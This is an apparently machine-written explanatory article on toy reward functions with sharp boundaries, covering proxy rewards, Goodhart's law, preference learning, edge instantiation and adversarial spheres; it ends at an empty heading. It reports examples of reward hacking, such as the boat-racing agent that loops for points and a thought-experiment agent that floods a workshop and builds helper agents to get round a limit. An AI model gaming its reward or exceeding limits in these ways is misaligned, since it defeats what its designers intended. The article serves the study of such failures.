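# Toy reward functions with sharp boundaries in alignment research

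## What is a toy reward function with a sharp boundary, and why use one?

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each state or outcome according to how good it is. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error, this rule defines the task, and the system changes its behavior in whatever way raises the numbers. The rule is easy to write for chess but hard to write for most other tasks. Much of the research in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people want, is about what happens when the rule is slightly wrong.

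A toy reward function with a sharp boundary is simple enough to draw. It rises gently across some region of outcomes and drops steeply past the region's edge. Because researchers write the function, they know the correct reward for every outcome and can check what a learning system learned against it. The practice has no settled name and appears in both conference papers and forum posts.

The *true reward* is the reward function that represents what people want; in a toy setting, the experimenter writes it down. A *proxy* is the reward function that a system optimizes in place of the true one, whether a person wrote it by hand or a program learned it from data. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) gives the example of a designer, Alice, who writes a reward function for her robot and tests it in places without lava. The robot behaves well there, but later it meets lava, which Alice's proxy ignores,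 and drives straight in. A reward function that penalized lava would have produced the same behavior everywhere Alice tested, so she could not have told the two functions apart from her tests.

Alice's problem was that her *sampling distribution* gave lava a probability of zero. A sampling distribution is the set of probabilities with which outcomes appear in the data used to train or test a proxy.

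An *optimizer* is any process that shifts outcomes toward those its reward function scores highly. Examples include reinforcement learning and drawing a hundred candidate answers at random, then keeping the one with the highest score. *Optimizing power* is how strongly the optimizer concentrates on the highest-scoring outcomes, so keeping the best of ten thousand answers applies more optimizing power than keeping the best of a hundred. Goodhart's law is the observation that optimizing a proxy hard enough can lower the true reward.

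### Learning a reward function from comparisons

*Reward learning* means fitting a reward function to ratings, comparisons or demonstrations. Comparisons matter most here. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games and asked which clip was better. They fitted a reward function to the answers while training a system to maximize that function. In some domains, people found it easier to compare clips than to give an absolute score.

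To turn answers into numbers, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It makes the probability that a person prefers outcome a to outcome b depend on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma(R(a) - R(b)) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(a) - R(b))}}$$

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. Fitting means adjusting the learned rewards until the formula makes people's answers as probable as possible. The fitted function then serves as the proxy.

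Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every reward leaves every probability unchanged, so comparisons can determine only the differences between rewards, not where zero lies.

Because the S-curve is flat at its ends, direct comparisons across a cliff show which side is worse but almost nothing about how much worse. A lead of 10 points gives a probability of about 99.995%, and a lead of 20 is within about two parts in a billion of certainty. In practice the curve may level off sooner. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random one time in ten, which caps the probability at 95%.

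### The edge

Nearly all the functions in question have the same form. Take a simple reward f and a region S of acceptable outcomes. Inside S the true reward is f, and outside S it is f minus a penalty P:

$$R(x) = \begin{cases} f(x), & x \in S \\ f(x) - P, & x \notin S \end{cases}$$

The outcomes outside S make up the *penalty region*. A *sharp boundary* is an edge in the space of outcomes where the true reward falls by a large amount over a very short distance.

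*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a world of this kind in its set of small grid puzzles for testing learning agents. The agent has to reach a goal and may push a box on the way. Its reward, f, is 50 points for reaching the goal, minus one for each step. The agent trains on f, but the researchers grade it on f minus P, where P is a penalty hidden from the agent. P is 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner, where it is permanently stuck. In Gymnasium's *Cliff Walking*, an older textbook task, the penalty is part of the reward the agent receives. The agent loses one point for each step and 100 for a step into the cliff.

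A sharp boundary can take several shapes, which behave differently. One is a jump, where the reward changes from one value to another with nothing in between. *Zero Collapse* (Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald, 2026) gives an example from first-price auctions, where the winner pays what it bid. A bid below the rival's earns nothing, and a bid above it earns the value of the item minus the bid. If the item is worth 10 and the rival bids 5, bidding 4.99 earns zero and bidding 5.01 earns 4.99. The best bid is right next to bids that earn nothing, which is a problem for anything that learns by small adjustments.

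A steep slope, unlike a jump, is continuous. The reward might fall from 7 to −12.9 as x goes from 7 to 7.1, passing through every value in between. Enough samples from that narrow strip would reveal the slope, whereas a jump stays abrupt at any scale. With little data, though, the two usually look the same, because twenty samples drawn uniformly at random from a range of ten units will miss a strip 0.1 wide about four times in five.

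A sharp boundary can also be a threshold on a count. Suppose a frame has twelve bolts and stands with up to three missing, but falls with four. There is no intermediate case between three and four. The natural measure of distance between two versions of the frame is the number of bolts that differ, and removing a single bolt can make the frame fall.

The running example from here on is a jump, about as plain as one can make it. Outcomes are numbers x from 0 to 10, and

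$$R(x) = \begin{cases} x, & 0 \le x \le 7 \\ x - 20, & 7 < x \le 10 \end{cases}$$

The graph is a straight line that rises from 0 to 7, drops 20 points, then rises at the same rate from just above −13 to −10 at the right-hand end. The best outcome is x = 7, and the worst outcomes are immediately past it. The drop can't be predicted from the shape of the line up to 7. If the sampling distribution is uniform, three samples in ten land in the penalty region and the average true reward is −1. If the samples cluster around x = 3, hardly any land in the penalty region.

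### Why work with something so small

The main reason to use a toy reward function is that researchers know the true reward. Christiano and colleagues noted that knowing the reward function behind the preferences in their experiments let them measure exactly how well the trained system did by it, rather than only watch its behavior and judge. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) uses a known reward to expose errors in a learned one. It fitted a reward function to the true rewards of an expert agent's moves in a small grid world with a goal square, then changed the world and compared the learned values with the true ones. With the goal removed, the learned function returned a value close to 1 where the true reward was 0, and with many goals added, it returned a negative number where the true reward was 1.

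Knowing the true rewards also helps separate harmless errors in a proxy reward from dangerous ones. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes the classic danger as a bad output getting a higher proxy reward than the best output. Maximizing the proxy can then lead to reward hacking, where the model scores highly for doing the wrong thing. A middling proxy reward for a bad output can also do harm by stalling training near that output. Checking for either error requires the true rewards, which take one line of code to compute in a toy setting.

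Experiments with a toy reward are also quick to run, because a program can replace the human judges. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds on an average comparison, and an experiment used between half an hour and five hours of human time. The researchers also used a synthetic oracle, a program that looks up the true reward and answers immediately. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) describes synthetic preferences as the standard approach in reward modelling and gives the cost of experiments with people as the reason. For the running example, a laptop can produce a million comparisons in less time than it takes to recruit a volunteer.

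Small settings let a researcher change one thing at a time. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), the true reward has three adjustable weights, for lava, for the goal and for staying alive. The experiments vary only the mismatch between the options a simulated person chose from and the options the robot assumes the person had. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) introduced a toy setting after a training method for language models had failed to improve the results the researchers cared about. In this setting, an action earns 1 if its score reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. The researchers kept the threshold fixed in training and moved it in testing, which changed only the difficulty of the task.

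Some results about toy reward functions can also be proved, and a proof can guarantee a result over a whole range of cases, which no experiment on a large model could do. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) works through an example with a handful of states and two parameters, ε and M. The learned reward function ends up matching each state's long-run value, so it rewards a state that is useful for reaching others as if that state were good in itself. The paper proves that maximizing the learned reward yields an average true reward of −1 for every ε between 0 and 1 and every M above a stated bound. With ε = 0.5 and M = 11, the best achievable average is 2.5.

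Leike and colleagues also offered their grids as minimal safety checks, since an algorithm that misbehaves in a ten-by-ten grid is unlikely to behave well somewhere more complicated. Passing these checks proves little about how an algorithm will behave elsewhere, but researchers still return to such simple worlds. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, rewrote the 2017 grids as text puzzles because most recent cases of reward hacking were discovered after the fact, in leading models whose size, cost and secrecy make controlled retraining impractical.

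### What the experimenter has to assume

All this assumes there is a true reward to write down. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states explicitly that one underlying reward function exists and that the training data come from it through some process such as human choice. This holds by construction in a toy world but is doubtful for real people. Leike and colleagues concede that outside the grid the true function is only implicit in what the designer hopes for, and that neither designer nor agent has access to it. Lambert is more skeptical, noting that preferences drift and that a reward model at best reduces many dimensions to one number. He also cites behavioral economists who doubt that preferences exist at all, except as a way to describe choices. People also disagree with one another, and, as *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference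 to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) acknowledges, reward learning does not settle whose reward to learn or how to combine several people's values.

The toy also specifies the variable on which the boundary is defined. In the running example, each outcome is a number x, and the boundary is at x = 7. Real outcomes don't come with such a variable already chosen. Stuart Armstrong's *Full toy model for preference learning* describes a robot that sorts blue eggs from red cubes, and for most of the exercise Armstrong assumes that the robot's terms already refer to the right things. He then introduces purple cubes. If the robot is to ignore them, it needs a sharp boundary somewhere between a slightly purple red cube and a slightly red purple one. The position of that boundary depends on how the learning algorithm extrapolates, on default choices, or on the robot's preferences about its own preferences.

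### The worry behind the exercise

Researchers tolerate these assumptions because of a worry that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, described in *Value is Fragile* in January 2009. He argued that a future that does not inherit human values in reliable detail "will contain almost nothing of worth". A mind with nearly all human values except boredom might replay a single perfect experience until the end of time. A mind that valued the feeling of discovery, but not actual discovery, would fill the future with illusions. One that placed no value on conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. The Alignment Forum's *Complexity of value* compares this to a telephone number, where dialing nine of ten digits correctly does not reach a person who is 90% like your friend. Yudkowsky was writing about losing a whole dimension of value, and he added that not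 every such loss would be fatal. The broader claim now called *value fragility* is that small errors in specified values, when strongly optimized, lose most of what is valuable.

Small errors in a reward function need not cause large losses. *Formalizing the fragility of values*, a short research proposal, takes the worry about such errors seriously but also observes that small changes usually have small effects. Suppose the true reward were a smooth hill, 7 − (x − 7)², and a proxy put the peak at 7.2 instead of 7. Optimizing the proxy would yield a true reward of 6.96, which is 0.04 below the maximum. In the running example, the same misplacement yields −12.8. People build toy reward functions around a sharp boundary because it is the simplest feature that turns a small error into a large loss. Whether human values contain such boundaries is disputed.

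The remaining questions are what learners and optimizers do when the true reward has a sharp boundary like this one, and how much of the answer holds for real human values, which nobody has managed to write down.

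## What goes wrong when a learner fits such a function and an optimizer maximizes it?

In the running example, outcomes range from 0 to 10, and the true reward is x up to x = 7 and x − 20 beyond it, so the best outcome is 7, with a reward of 7. Suppose a learner sees some outcomes with their true rewards and fits a proxy to them. An optimizer then picks the outcome with the highest proxy reward. How far its true reward falls below 7 depends on which outcomes the learner saw and which shapes it can fit.

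### Three learners

In the first example, a learner sees only outcomes from 0 to 6 and fits a straight line by least squares, which minimizes average squared error. Every reward in its data equals x, so it fits the line x exactly. The optimizer picks 10, where the proxy reward is 10 and the true reward is −10. The loss, or shortfall from the best achievable reward, is 17 points.

A weaker optimizer can achieve a higher true reward with the same proxy. Suppose candidates follow a bell curve centered on x = 3 with a standard deviation of 1, and the optimizer keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The average true reward is 3 for a single candidate, 4.5 for the best of 10, 5.4 for the best of 100 and 5.6 for the best of 1,000. It then falls to 1.4 for the best of 10,000 and −11.8 for the best of 100,000, although the proxy reward keeps rising. Anyone who stopped testing at 1,000 candidates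 would have concluded that more search helps. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) discusses the same danger in language models that draft N answers and return the one a learned reward function scores highest. When N is large, the method can select poor answers that score well.

If the straight-line learner instead gets data spread evenly over the whole range, the penalty region makes the slope negative, and the fit is 6.6 − 1.52x. The optimizer then picks 0, where the proxy reward is 6.6 and the true reward is 0. This choice is too cautious, since it gives up all 7 available points to stay 7 units away from the cliff. More data will not fix this, because a sloping straight line always peaks at one end of the range. If the penalty were below about 7.9 instead of 20, the slope would stay positive and the optimizer would pick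 10 again.

A third learner is given the function's shape and has to estimate only where the edge is. An error of 0.01 in either direction makes its proxy wrong on 0.1% of the range. If it puts the edge at 7.01, the optimizer picks 7.01 and gets a true reward of −12.99. If it puts the edge at 6.99, the optimizer picks 6.99 and gets only 0.01 less than the maximum.

| Proxy | Mean squared error from 0 to 10 | Optimizer's pick | True reward | Loss |
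|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line fitted to 0–6 | 120 | 10 | −10 | 17 |
| Line fitted to 0–10 | 31 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Right shape, edge at 7.01 | 0.4 | 7.01 | −12.99 | 19.99 |
| Right shape, edge at 6.99 | 0.4 | 6.99 | 6.99 | 0.01 |

### Why average error does not predict loss

The proxy with its edge at 7.01 ties for the lowest average error in the table but has the largest loss. The average counts every outcome equally, while an optimizer picks the outcomes with the highest proxy rewards, and a badly overrated outcome is likely to be among them. If the proxy underrates a good outcome, the optimizer picks the next best, which in this example is almost as good.

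Counting correctly ordered pairs doesn't help either, because the proxies with edges at 7.01 and 6.99 each order 99.8% of random pairs of outcomes correctly. Ranking accuracy is a common test for the reward models used to train language models. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* criticizes it for treating all misrankings as equally harmful, and notes that it often correlates poorly with how well a language model performs after training. The paper's own measures, which weight errors by the harm they do, usually correlate better, though sometimes still weakly. Sriraman and Block prove that a low rate of pairwise errors does not guarantee a small loss of true reward.

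Reward models can also differ in the size of their ranking errors. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) compared a standard Bradley–Terry model with one built for graded answers. The standard model's errors averaged 3.8 points and reached 20, while the other model's averaged 0.5 and never exceeded 2.5. Accuracy improved much less. Each model scores in its own units, so the second model's errors may be smaller partly because its scores are smaller overall.

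Even a modest reward error at a single state can keep an agent from pursuing the goal. In one example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, the proxy is correct everywhere except at a stepping-stone state on the way to the goal, where it gives a twentieth of the goal's reward. An agent that maximizes this proxy stays at the stepping stone because going on to the goal would commit it to a very long wait in an ordinary state afterward.

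If the proxy is within ε of the true reward at every outcome, the optimizer can lose at most 2ε, because the proxy can underrate the best outcome by at most ε and overrate the chosen one by at most ε. A sharp boundary makes this guarantee very hard to get, since misplacing the edge by any distance creates an error of 20 points somewhere. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) shows that maximizing a proxy can drive the true reward to its lowest value even when the two disagree on only a tiny share of outcomes.

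### How much data it takes to find the edge

Suppose each observation shows, without error, whether an outcome is in the penalty region. With n outcomes drawn at random from 0 to 10, the closest good outcome to the edge is on average 10/n below it, and the closest bad one is 10/n above it. The gap is therefore about 20/n, and narrowing it to 0.01 takes about 2,000 observations.

A learner that chooses its own examples needs far fewer of them. It queries 5 and gets the label "good," queries 7.5 and gets "bad," then queries 6.25, and so on, each time halving the interval that contains the boundary. After ten queries, the interval is narrower than 0.01. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) states the general result that, for a target error of ε, the number of random examples needed grows in proportion to 1/ε, while the number of chosen examples grows only with log(1/ε). By a formula in *Activized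 Learning* (2011), log₂(m) + 1 chosen examples can replace m random ones, so 12 can replace 2,000.

More observations narrow the gap, but that doesn't by itself reduce the loss. A learner that puts its edge in the middle of the gap overshoots the true edge about half the time, however narrow the gap is, so its average loss stays near 10 points whether it has 20 random observations or 2 million. With 2,000 observations, putting the edge at the last outcome known to be good would cut the average loss to about 0.005, but every position in the gap fits the data equally well.

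If one answer in ten is wrong at random, the learner needs more questions. It can repeat each question and take the majority answer. A bound in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) implies that asking each of the ten questions 34 times, or 340 questions in all, is enough for 95% confidence. Methods that weigh all the answers together need fewer. For a thousand possible positions and this error rate, *Noisy Adaptive Group Testing via Noisy Binary Search* (2021) gives a bound of about 19 questions plus smaller terms. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) proves a matching lower limit, so there is little room for improvement.

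The number of questions also depends on where the wrong answers fall. *An Adaptive Strategy for Active Learning with Smooth Decision Boundary* (2017) finds that it still grows only logarithmically in 1/ε if answers stay clearly better than chance right up to the boundary, but grows as a power of 1/ε if their accuracy falls to chance there. A sharp boundary is the favorable case because even the questions closest to it get clear answers. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people prefer x = 7 to x = 0 about 99.9% of the time and almost never prefer x = 7.01 to x = 0.

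Halving works only because everything on one side of the edge is good and everything on the other side is bad. If the only bad region is instead an interval 0.01 wide somewhere on the line, learning that 5 is good gives no information about which side of 5 the interval is on. Random questions would take a thousand tries on average to hit it. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) proves that choosing which points to ask about helps greatly with thresholds but hardly at all with intervals like this one.

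### Comparisons hide the size of the penalty

Comparisons locate a cliff easily but measure its height poorly, because the logistic curve is nearly flat at its ends. Suppose people compare x = 7 with an outcome just past it a million times and never choose the worse one. At 95% confidence, this would show only that the penalty is more than about 13, so the data could not distinguish a penalty of 20 from one of 200. A larger penalty always fits such data slightly better, so the fitted value depends on when training stops or on whatever limit the programmer placed on rewards.

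The most informative comparison across the edge is between the worst good outcome, x = 0, and the best bad one, x = 10. These are only 10 points apart, and the formula predicts a reversal about once in 22,000 comparisons. Real people make careless mistakes far more often. At the rate Christiano and colleagues assumed, carelessness alone reverses one comparison in 20, which hides the much rarer reversals the formula predicts.

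Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, give the general relation. For two outcomes whose rewards differ by Δ, an error in the estimated preference probability P turns into an error in the estimated reward r of roughly

$$|\hat r - r| \approx \frac{|\hat P - P|}{\sigma'(\Delta)}$$

where σ′ is the slope of the logistic curve. At a difference of 3 points the slope is 0.045, so being off by one percentage point in the probability means being off by about 0.2 in the reward. At 20 points the slope is about two billionths. This is why the data requirements of the earlier algorithms they discuss grow exponentially with the range of rewards.

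Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, conclude that people should compare outcomes that are close in reward. A large difference could then be measured in small steps. The drop in the running example can't be measured this way, because no outcome has a reward between 0 and −10. A steep slope would provide intermediate outcomes, but only if someone sampled the narrow strip it occupies. The advice is also in tension with another finding in the paper, that people judge more comparisons correctly when the answers are to different questions, which tends to widen the differences in reward.

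Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) describe the same tension in terms of margin and connectivity in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* Large margins between rewards make the order easy to learn, while accurate reward values depend on how well the comparisons link the outcomes. They trained reward models on four real datasets and tested them all on data of the same kind as one of the four. The model trained on HH-RLHF had larger margins than the one trained on SHP but much weaker links to the test data. It ordered 74% of test pairs correctly, compared with 78% for the SHP model.

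Comparisons with a very bad outcome are also a poor way to rank two good ones. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) considers a dataset in which outcome i beats k 99% of the time and k beats j 2% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, i should then beat j 67% of the time. That prediction drops to 50% if the 99% is changed to 98%, and rises to 95% if it is changed to 99.9%.

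Perfect judges would make the problem worse, because their answers would reveal only the order of the outcomes. In the running example, any penalty above 10 gives the same order, so these judges would give identical answers for penalties of 20 and 200. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove that, with infinite data, judges' mistakes reveal the sizes of reward differences if they follow the Bradley–Terry pattern exactly. They warn that many other patterns of mistakes would not reveal these sizes.

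The size of the penalty matters when chance affects the outcome. Suppose that aiming for x = 7 overshoots the edge 5% of the time, while aiming for 5 is safe. With a penalty of 20, aiming for 7 earns 6 on average and is the better choice. With a penalty of 200, it earns −3 on average and is the worse choice. A learner that can't tell the two penalties apart can't tell which aim is better. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank outcomes correctly, which is true if the optimizer picks a single outcome and gets exactly that outcome. Chen and colleagues' algorithm avoids the exponential growth in the number of comparisons needed by comparing new answers with the system's own improving answers rather than with poor ones.

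The size of each improvement also matters when a system has to choose between them. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare correcting an obvious typo with correcting dangerous medical advice. Almost everyone prefers the corrected version in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model rates the two improvements as equally important. They prove that no algorithm using only such choices can always find the model people would like best. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) raises the related worry that an agent trained on racing games, where leaving the road brings a small penalty, might treat leaving the road as minor where the stakes are higher.

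One remedy is to ask people how much they would pay for an improvement. Whitfill and Slocum collected over 25,000 such judgments, which took 6–10% more time per item. A model trained on these amounts predicted unseen ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on plain choices, though the test favors the first model, and nobody actually paid. Choices between gambles also work in principle. For example, a person could choose between x = 0 for certain and a gamble that yields 7 but might land just past the edge. The gamble breaks even at a 35% chance of landing past the edge if the penalty is 20, and at 3.5% if it is 200.

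### Why optimizers end up at extremes

With the straight-line proxies, the optimizer ended up at 10 and 0, the two ends of the range. *Edge instantiation*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, names this tendency. The outcome that maximizes a proxy tends to lie at an extreme of what is possible, where it may look nothing like what people had in mind. The "edge" is the limit of the available options, which need not be where the true reward drops.

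In one dimension, the optimizer keeps moving uphill on the proxy until it reaches a peak, a drop, or the end of the range. With several variables, maximizing some of them tends to push the rest to extremes, a point Arbital credits to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Arbital's example is a system told to maximize the number of smiling faces, which makes each face as tiny as possible to fit more of them. In OpenAI's boat-racing experiment, an agent rewarded for hitting targets circled in a lagoon, repeatedly catching fire, and scored 20% more than human players without finishing the course.

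*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves a version of this. If a proxy always rises with the attributes it includes, and the optimization settles on a final state, then every attribute the proxy leaves out ends at its minimum. Suppose a team divides ten hours between building and testing, and the true reward is the square root of the building hours plus the square root of the testing hours. Five hours of each earns 4.5. A proxy that counts only building leads to ten hours of building and no testing, which earns 3.2, a moderate loss of about 29%. If the true reward also includes a 20-point penalty for testing less than one hour, the same choice earns −16.8. Edge instantiation takes the optimizer to the extreme, where the sharp boundary makes the loss much larger.

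Patching the proxy often just moves the optimum to another extreme. Arbital describes an agent that floods a workshop when told to fill a cauldron. If it is forbidden to move more than 50 kilograms itself, it builds other agents to carry the water. If it scores 1 for a full cauldron and 0 otherwise, it still floods the room to raise the chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%. These are thought experiments, but the running example shows the same problem numerically. Someone who saw the first learner's proxy fail at x = 10 might forbid anything above 9. The optimizer would then pick 9 and earn −11, worse than before. A limit of 8 would give −12, and only a limit of 7 or less would help.

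### When a small error stays small

*Formalizing the fragility of values* gives no proof for its claim that small errors cost little when values are smooth. For a hill that curves downward everywhere, the proof is short. Let the hill's curvature be at least m, and let the proxy's slope differ from the true slope by at most s. At the proxy's peak the proxy is flat, so the true slope there is at most s, and the hill's curvature then limits the loss:

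$$\text{loss} \le \frac{s^2}{2m}$$

Halving the error in the slope cuts this limit to a quarter. For the earlier hill, 7 − (x − 7)², with its peak misplaced at 7.2, m is 2 and s is 0.4. The limit is then 0.04, which equals the loss found earlier.

A smooth reward function does not protect against an error with a large slope, even if the error is simple to describe, like the proposal's example of a misplaced minus sign. Reversing the sign of this hill sends the optimizer to x = 0, where the true reward is −42.

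A cliff does no harm if the reward peaks well before it. Suppose the true reward is 7 − (x − 5)² up to x = 7, with 20 points subtracted beyond that. The best outcome is x = 5, and an optimizer would still choose it if the proxy put the edge at 7.01 or left out the cliff altogether.

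## What changes when outcomes have many dimensions?

In one dimension, the running example has a single edge at x = 7, and ten well-chosen questions locate it to within 0.01. Real outcomes usually differ in many ways. To extend the example, let an outcome be a point in d dimensions, and let x be its distance from a fixed center. The true reward is still x up to 7 and x − 20 beyond that. The good outcomes now fill a ball of radius 7, and everything outside it is the penalty region. Along any ray from the center, the reward is the same as in the one-dimensional example.

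### Volume near the surface

Shrinking a ball's radius by 1% multiplies its volume by 0.99 once for each dimension, so the share of the volume within 1% of the surface is

$$1 - 0.99^d$$

In a d-dimensional ball, the outer layer with a thickness of 1% of the radius contains 2% of the volume for a disk (d = 2), 63% for d = 100 and 99% for d = 500. Other shapes behave similarly. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) relies on the general result that trimming a thin layer off a high-dimensional set leaves very little volume.

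Nearly every good outcome a learner sees is close to the edge, but the edge is now a surface, and a learner that doesn't know the surface is round has to locate it separately in every direction. Six samples spaced evenly around a circle leave no direction more than 30 degrees from a sample. In 500 dimensions, the directions within even 60 degrees of a given sample make up less than one part in 10³² of all directions, so no dataset could cover every direction.

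Good outcomes also become hard to find by chance. If samples come uniformly from a ball of radius 10, about 3% are good in 10 dimensions, and about three in 10¹⁶ are good in 100 dimensions. Whoever collects the data must therefore already know roughly where the good outcomes are.

With many dimensions, an optimizer will go past the true edge if the proxy puts the edge too far out in even one direction. Suppose a learner guesses the edge separately along 100 directions and overshoots half the time. The chance that it overshoots in none of them is about one in 10³⁰. Because the proxy reward rises with distance, the optimizer picks the direction with the largest overshoot. It therefore loses about 20 points practically every time, even if all the overshoots are tiny, compared with an average loss of about 10 points from a single guess in one dimension.

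### The concentric-spheres experiment

A 2018 experiment showed that a learner can pass every ordinary test on a boundary like this and still get much of the boundary wrong. The experiment was about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) get them wrong. Image classifiers that do well on ordinary photographs often fail on copies with changes too small for people to notice.

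*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), first circulated as *Adversarial Spheres*, studies this in a setting where the right answer is known. It replaces photographs with points on two concentric spheres, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. The inner sphere has a radius of 1 and the outer a radius of 1.3, which was an arbitrary choice. Any closed surface in the gap between the spheres separates them perfectly.

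The main experiment used 500 dimensions. The researchers trained a neural network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million random points, and it made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere.

They then searched for errors by starting from a random point and repeatedly taking a small step in the direction that most increased the network's loss, until the network made a mistake. After each step, they moved the point back onto its original sphere so that the correct answer stayed the same. On the inner sphere, the nearest mistake was on average 0.18 away from a random point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. The network also confidently classified some points more than 2 units from the center as being on the inner sphere. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found no mistakes, although this doesn't prove there were none.

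The paper also proves a limit that applies to every classifier, whatever its design. If p is the accuracy on the inner sphere, E is the set of misclassified points there and n is the number of dimensions, the average distance d(E) from a random point to the nearest error satisfies

$$d(E) \le O\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a bell curve has a fraction p of its area to the left. In 500 dimensions, the paper's estimate of the limit is about 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and about 0.31 for an error rate of one in a trillion, so reducing the error rate by a factor of ten billion only roughly triples the limit.

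The proof uses a 1977 result showing that a set of errors on a sphere stays as far as possible from the other points when it forms a single cap around one pole. In high dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's area lies close to its equator, so even a cap with 1% of the area must extend almost to the equator, where most of the points are. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) shows more generally that, in d dimensions, the share of points farther than ε from a given set shrinks roughly like exp(−dε²).

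The theorem covers inner points that the classifier places on the outer sphere. If the inner sphere represents good outcomes, the harmful mistake is to classify a bad outcome as good, which means placing an outer point on the inner sphere. The same argument applies to outer points, with distances 1.3 times as large.

### Why random tests miss what a search finds

A simpler network in the same paper shows how 20 million random tests could find nothing. Its boundary is always an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere:

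$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2 = 1$$

The z values are a point's coordinates along the ellipsoid's axes, and the α values are numbers the network learns. The network places a point on the inner sphere if the sum is below 1, so it is right everywhere only if every α is between 0.59 and 1. When Gilmer and colleagues trained it on 50 million points, every α was in this range. When they trained it on 1 million, 325 of the 500 α values were outside the range (a chart caption in the paper gives 394). The second network still made no errors on 20 million random points, and they estimated its error rate at about 10⁻²⁰.

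A random point's length is spread over all 500 axes, so its sum is close to the average α, and the wrong values cancel out. Suppose one α is 1.5 and the other 499 are 0.8. A typical point on the inner sphere gives a sum of about 0.80, which is correct, while the point at the end of the bad axis gives 1.5. Mistakes occur where the coordinate along that axis exceeds about 0.53 in either direction, which is true of fewer than one random point in 10³⁷. A search that follows the slope reaches a mistake after moving only about 0.56 from a typical point.

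A reward-maximizing optimizer is like this search. If a learner fits an ellipsoid to the ball in the extended example, the proxy reward is highest at the tip of the ellipsoid's longest axis, where the learned edge is farthest out.

Ordinary training doesn't reliably fix such errors and can introduce them. Gilmer and colleagues started one of these networks with every α correct, then trained it as usual. Its average loss fell while its worst-case loss rose rapidly, and after 1,000 steps the search found mistakes again. They also calculated that, in 2,000 dimensions, a classifier can ignore 62% of the coordinates and still misclassify only about one in 10¹⁴ random points. An optimizer could then change those 1,240 coordinates arbitrarily without affecting the classifier's output.

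### What later work confirmed and disputed

*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) supports the geometric argument by proving a similar result for spheres, and it extends the analysis to images with pixel values between 0 and 1. The result holds only if each class takes up enough of the space.

The networks' failure on the spheres is due more to the learner than to the task. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that uses the distances between points to classify the same spheres almost perfectly, even under attack, from a modest amount of data. In high dimensions, two random points on the inner sphere are almost exactly √2 (about 1.41) apart, while any pair that includes an outer point is at least about 1.64 apart, so a cutoff just above √2 identifies the inner sphere.

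It is more doubtful that the theorem explains the errors of image classifiers. Gilmer and colleagues tried it on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They constructed a set of errors that covered 1% of the images but was on average 6.59 away from a random image. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors only 1.3 away. Geometry did not force those errors to be so close, and better training could in principle push them farther away. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) measured the effect on real datasets and concluded that it is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable.

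*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), by contrast, found rough agreement between the distance to the nearest error on real images and the distance predicted from errors under random noise. In one case the search found an error at 0.159 where the prediction was 0.081, and in another at 0.189 where the prediction was 0.246. This suggests that failures under visible random noise are related to failures under tiny deliberate changes.

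Pal and colleagues explain how the impossibility results can be true even though people see well. They prove that a classifier can withstand small changes to its inputs only if the data are concentrated in a tiny fraction of the space. They also prove that such a classifier exists if the classes are concentrated in well-separated regions, but the theorem doesn't provide a general way to find it.

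### "Ironing Out the Squiggles"

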